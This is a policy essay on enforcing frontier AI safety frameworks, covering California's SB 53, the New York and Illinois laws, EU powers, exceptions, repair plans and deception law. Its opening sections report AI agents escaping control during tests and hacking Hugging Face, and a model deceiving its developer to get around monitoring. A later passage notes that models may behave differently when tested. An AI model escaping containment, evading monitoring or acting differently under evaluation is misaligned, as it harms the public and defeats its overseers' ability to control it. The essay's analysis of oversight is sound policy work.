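In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had not applied these safeguards.

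OpenAI denied any violation. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company can't reliably tell when the safeguards are required. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and there seems to have been no public action under SB 53 over the model.

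The second test came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Under the statute, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

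California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that its agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state accuses the company of withholding details of the rest, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

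OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). It also said it takes such incidents seriously and will keep working with the attorney general. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. In a California case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted individual deceptive communications, and Johnson & Johnson owed about $302 million at $1,250 each. A developer could therefore owe far more under this older law against deception than under SB 53, which was written for AI.

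### New York, Illinois and the question of detail

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised the bill for requiring "reasonable" safeguards and barring companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. In March 2026 the state replaced much of the text with wording that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

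The governor had a fair point, since a company can't easily tell in advance what a court will call reasonable. But copying California mostly moves the vagueness from the statute to the companies' own documents. When New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules, and it could perhaps fix this by requiring every control to include a deadline. California's SB 53 gives no agency a general power to set what frameworks must contain.

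Illinois relies more on checking, through an annual outside audit of compliance that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. The audit and framework duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Penalties rise from up to $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. If Illinois doesn't also require specific wording, its auditors will struggle to certify compliance with terms such as "promptly".

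*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists the level of detail frameworks should have among the early choices that will shape California's approach "for years to come". It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own practices and government bodies verify what the companies claim. Verification suggests a minimum level of detail, because a regulator can verify a claim only if some possible evidence would show it to be false. A framework therefore needs at least a responsible person, a trigger, a deadline or pass mark, and a record. It doesn't need to describe a filter's code, because that description would help attackers and go out of date within months.

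### Requiring a company to redraft

The simplest response to a vague control is to make the company rewrite it. The European Union comes closest to doing this. Companies that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have to define measurable risk tiers. Within five business days of confirming their framework, they also have to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

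The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and ask a company to take measures to comply. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company for safeguards. It can also restrict a model or have the company withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

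None of these powers quite lets the AI Office edit a company's wording, but the power to demand information may work nearly as well. The AI Office could ask how many hours passed before staff acted on each of the last 20 misuse reports, and what limit the company intends to meet. The answer would replace "promptly" with a number, and the company can be fined if its answer is incorrect or misleading. The Act also lets the AI Office start a "structured dialogue" before it asks for measures. If the company then offers to add safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding.

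Legislators could also discourage ambiguity directly by requiring unclear safety frameworks to be read against the companies that wrote them. American courts often read unclear insurance policies against the insurer, because the insurer chose the words. A similar rule for safety frameworks would have made it harder for OpenAI to rely on the ambiguity in its own text. Companies would object that the state shouldn't punish them under a reading they could not have foreseen. A fair version would apply only after the regulator had pointed out the ambiguity and given the company 30 days to fix it.

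A company can abuse redrafting by choosing a limit it could never miss, such as 90 days to respond to a report of someone building a weapon. Regulators can err in the other direction by imposing the same limit on every company. Publishing the companies' limits side by side would help with both problems, because a company that chose 90 days when its rivals chose two days would have to explain why.

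### Recording an exception

Rewriting a control does not help when nobody can do what it requires. The power industry has a formal procedure for such cases. In 2008 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the North American grid. The drafts had let utilities rely on "reasonable business judgment" and accept some risks. FERC ordered NERC, the body that writes the standards, to remove that language but kept exceptions for technical feasibility, with conditions.

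Suppose that a utility has a 25-year-old device in a substation that can't lock out a user after repeated wrong passwords. The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The utility checks that the requirement allows an exception. Only requirements with wording such as "where technically feasible" do.
2. It identifies the device and explains why it can't comply. Accepted reasons include technical limits, danger to people or to the reliability of the grid, and costs that far exceed the benefit.
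3. It proposes compensating measures, such as putting the device in a locked cabinet and monitoring every connection to it.
4. A regional body accepts or rejects the request.
5. The utility keeps the measures in place and reports material changes. NERC reports to FERC on the exceptions as a whole.

The utility does not escape the requirement, because an auditor can still penalise it for neglecting the locked cabinet.

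Utilities filed thousands of requests for exceptions in the first few years, many of them for old equipment that could not run antivirus software or enforce complex passwords. Regional staff spent a lot of time on nearly identical paperwork. NERC later rewrote the malware requirement so that a utility had to "deter, detect, or prevent malicious code" on a system as a whole, by any suitable method. A utility could then protect an old device with defenses on the surrounding network instead of requesting an exception. If most companies apply for the same exception, the regulator should probably rewrite the rule.

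Exceptions often stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also run the state's AI office, dealt with this in its cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. The 2017 version let a firm use other protections if it found encryption infeasible, with a yearly review by its head of security. By 2024 encrypting data sent over outside networks had become routine, and the department ended the exception for that data but kept it for stored data.

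There are few frontier AI developers, so a regulator could read every request for an exception closely. It should publish the name of the control, the compensating measure and the expiry date, and withhold only details that would help an attacker. It should also refuse to treat "our competitors don't do this" as a technical limit, because the developer could implement the control and has decided not to.

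### Accepting a dated repair plan

A repair plan suits a control that the company knows how to carry out but hasn't yet put in place. American federal agencies keep a "plan of action and milestones" for weaknesses in their computer systems. Under 2001 guidance from the White House budget office, each entry lists the weakness, the office responsible, the money needed, the milestones and the completion date. An agency that misses the date must leave it unchanged and record the delay separately, so a reader can see that a repair due in March 2024 is still open two years later.

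Repair plans have a mixed record, because writing a plan is much easier than finishing the work. In November 2014 the inspector general of the US Office of Personnel Management, which holds files on federal employees, reported that 11 major systems were running without a valid security authorisation and that many planned repairs were long overdue. The following year the office disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people. Some of the intrusions began before the report, so the overdue repairs may not have caused the theft.

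The US Defense Department now has stricter rules for contractors that handle sensitive information. A contractor can receive conditional approval with some requirements unmet only if it scores at least 88 out of 110 on its assessment. It can't postpone most of the important requirements, and the approval lapses if it doesn't finish the outstanding work within 180 days. A similar rule for AI could let a developer postpone a documentation fix but not the test of its pathogen filter.

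There also needs to be a consequence for missing the fixed deadline. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who wants companies to be required to fix deficiencies so that outside evaluation doesn't become a "checkbox exercise".

Regulators should also estimate how much harm could occur while a company carries out its plan. If people make 500 attempts a month to misuse a model and the filter misses 10% of them, about 300 attempts will succeed over a six-month plan. That might be tolerable for spam but not for help with a biological weapon. In the second case, the company should add a temporary measure or turn off the feature.

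A developer cannot honestly set a completion date for a control that depends on an unsolved research problem. Promising to "detect all deceptive models by June" would repeat the mistake the oil companies made with their spill plan. The developer can instead promise to run specific experiments by then.

### Demanding what does not exist yet

*International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) shows how much a regulator needs to know before it requires technology that does not yet exist. The case arose from the 1970 law that led American car makers to fit catalytic converters.

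Manufacturers could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the 1975 standards for a year. They had to show, among other things, that they had tried in good faith and that effective technology was not available. The EPA refused. No car had met the standards after the required 50,000 miles of driving, so the agency took results from shorter tests, adjusted them for factors such as wear and cleaner petrol, and predicted that the manufacturers would succeed.

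A federal appeals court sent the decision back to the EPA. It held that once the companies had presented evidence that the technology was unavailable, the EPA had to show that its method of prediction was reliable. The court also weighed the harm from wrongly refusing the extra year, which might force a large manufacturer to stop production and could put many people out of work, against the harm from wrongly granting it, which would be somewhat dirtier air for a while. In April 1973 the EPA granted the suspension but set interim standards, with stricter ones for California. Manufacturers used the converters to meet these standards.

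The court's reasoning could lead to the opposite result for some AI risks. If a regulator wrongly holds back a model for a year, the company loses money and the public loses a year of the model's benefits. But if the regulator wrongly lets a company release the weights of a model that helps people start epidemics, it can't undo the mistake. The regulator should still have to explain its forecast, but it has good reason to put more of the burden of proof on the developer.

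Companies can exploit the method by investing little and then claiming that the required controls are impossible. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. A regulator can guard against this by asking for research budgets and test results, and by refusing to extend deadlines for a company that has barely tried. Companies can also cheat on tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI regulator has a harder version of this problem because a model may behave differently in a test even if nobody at the company intended it to.

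Requiring companies to invent a new control works best where success is easy to measure in normal use. A regulator could reasonably require watermark detectors to meet a lower error rate in three years than they can today. It would have trouble requiring a tool that finds every hidden ability in a model, since nobody could tell whether a company had built one.

### Treating the claim as deceptive

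A regulator may not need an AI law to act when a company overstates what a technique can do. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing put the tool's accuracy on general text at 53%. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, keep the evidence for any claims it made, and notify customers. In an earlier case, the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. In both cases the FTC compared the company's claims with its evidence, so it did not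 have to decide how accurate such a tool should be.

This makes deception law a good fit for claims such as "tamperproof watermark". The regulator can act quickly, and the remedy reaches the customers who relied on the claim. But the law leaves a large gap, because courts tend to treat statements such as "we take safety seriously" as advertising talk that nobody would rely on. Like SB 53, it therefore favours companies that say nothing specific.

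Suing companies over their published safety claims could make honest ones more secretive. A prosecutor can dispute a claim like "our filter stopped 93% of attempts", so a developer may decide it is safer to publish nothing. Regulators can reduce this risk by promising not to sue over a test result if the company gives the date, method and known limits, and corrects the result when new evidence appears. SB 53's good-faith exception already offers something similar.

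The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of its general ban on deception, but it can if the company later breaks an FTC order. Its priorities also change with administrations. In December 2025, it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews.

### Forbidding the activity until the control exists

A government can withhold approval until a required control can be carried out, as California did with nuclear power. In 1976 the state barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of their high-level waste. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that the state had an economic reason for it. The country still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants, and California has approved no new nuclear plants since.

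Supporters can say that the law stopped the state from adding to a problem nobody had solved. The law also shows how a temporary ban can become permanent when the condition for lifting it depends on someone else. Utilities could not build the repository themselves, and people who opposed nuclear power for other reasons had little interest in seeing one built. Many of the plants that California did not build would have replaced fossil fuels, which also cause harm.

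A ban on an AI activity should name the activity narrowly, define the evidence that would end the ban, and let the developer produce that evidence. For example, a regulator could rule that "no agent may have open internet access during hacking tests until outside testers have failed to break out of the test environment in 500 attempts." This rule meets all three conditions and leaves the company free to carry on with other research, while a rule such as "no advanced AI until it is safe" meets none of the conditions.

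Politicians are becoming more willing to consider such limits. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development with what they call "speed limits". A speed limit on all development would be much broader than a ban tied to one missing control, and a regulator would find it harder to decide when to end it.

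### The case for flexible rules

Some people would rather leave most of this to companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should start by requiring transparency, because detailed rules can't keep up with AI. Flexible rules are also easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the most burdensome state proposals failed while moderate ones became law. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Cato Institute, 2026) calls the voluntary White House accord "in many ways a positive step".

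The argument about speed is strong against rules that dictate a method, but much weaker against rules that require a company to state its own target. With a target such as "outside testers succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts", a developer can still replace its filter every week. If the target becomes obsolete, the company can change it and publish the reason.

A rule that sets a goal can fail when inspectors cannot check whether the goal has been met. In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code. The code required outside walls to keep out water that could cause damage, but let builders choose how. Many used new kinds of cladding over untreated timber, and local inspectors often had no good way to judge whether a design would stay dry. Tens of thousands of homes leaked and rotted, and a 2009 estimate for the government put the cost at about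 NZ$11 billion. The goal was sensible, and flexible methods also produced many sound buildings, but the country needed better tests of new designs before builders used them on so many houses.

AI regulators especially need to test whether safeguards work, because a failed safeguard may leave no visible sign. Flexible rules can work if the regulator has staff who can question a company's evidence and the power to act when that evidence is poor. A state that has neither would be better off with a few simple, specific requirements that a generalist can check.

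### Deciding on three controls

Suppose a regulator with all these powers reviews a developer's framework and finds three bad controls. The developer plans to release the weights of a new model in six weeks.

When a control is as vague as "We act promptly on reports of serious misuse," the regulator should ask for the company's records and then require a redraft within 30 days. Suppose the records show that the company acted on 19 of the last 20 reports within 24 hours and took nine days on the other. The regulator can then reject a 30-day limit for acting on reports as far too lax and accept "within 24 hours, with a written explanation to the head of safety for any delay". A fine would be unfair at this stage, because the company has broken no clear rule and already acts promptly on most reports. If the company refuses to choose a limit, the regulator should set one.

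The infeasible control is "Before release, we verify that the model has no hidden dangerous abilities." The company should withdraw this sentence and apply for a recorded six-month exception, because clearer wording would not make the promise possible to keep and nobody can honestly give a completion date for a repair plan. As compensating controls, the company could plant hidden abilities in ten test models and publish how many its evaluators find, and offer the new model only through its own servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw access. It could not do either once the weights were public, so the exception should not cover the planned public release. If the company rejects these terms, the regulator should forbid the release until the company has another way to contain the risk.

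The claim "Unlearning has removed knowledge of biological weapons from the model" overstates what the control does. The regulator should act within days, because cloud providers and customers may be relying on the claim. The company should correct it publicly, for example by saying that the model refuses such requests in ordinary use but that further training may restore the knowledge. It should then redo its release decision on the assumption that the knowledge is still there. Whether the regulator also brings a deception case should depend on what the company knew. If its own engineers had restored the knowledge with a day's training and managers published the claim anyway, a penalty is justified. If the company reasonably relied on tests that later research overturned, a correction is enough, unless it repeats the claim after that research is known.

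In California today, SB 53 alone would not let the attorney general do most of this. He could seek a penalty for the overclaim and perhaps for the failed verification. To delay the release, he would probably need a court injunction under another law, and he would have six weeks to get it.
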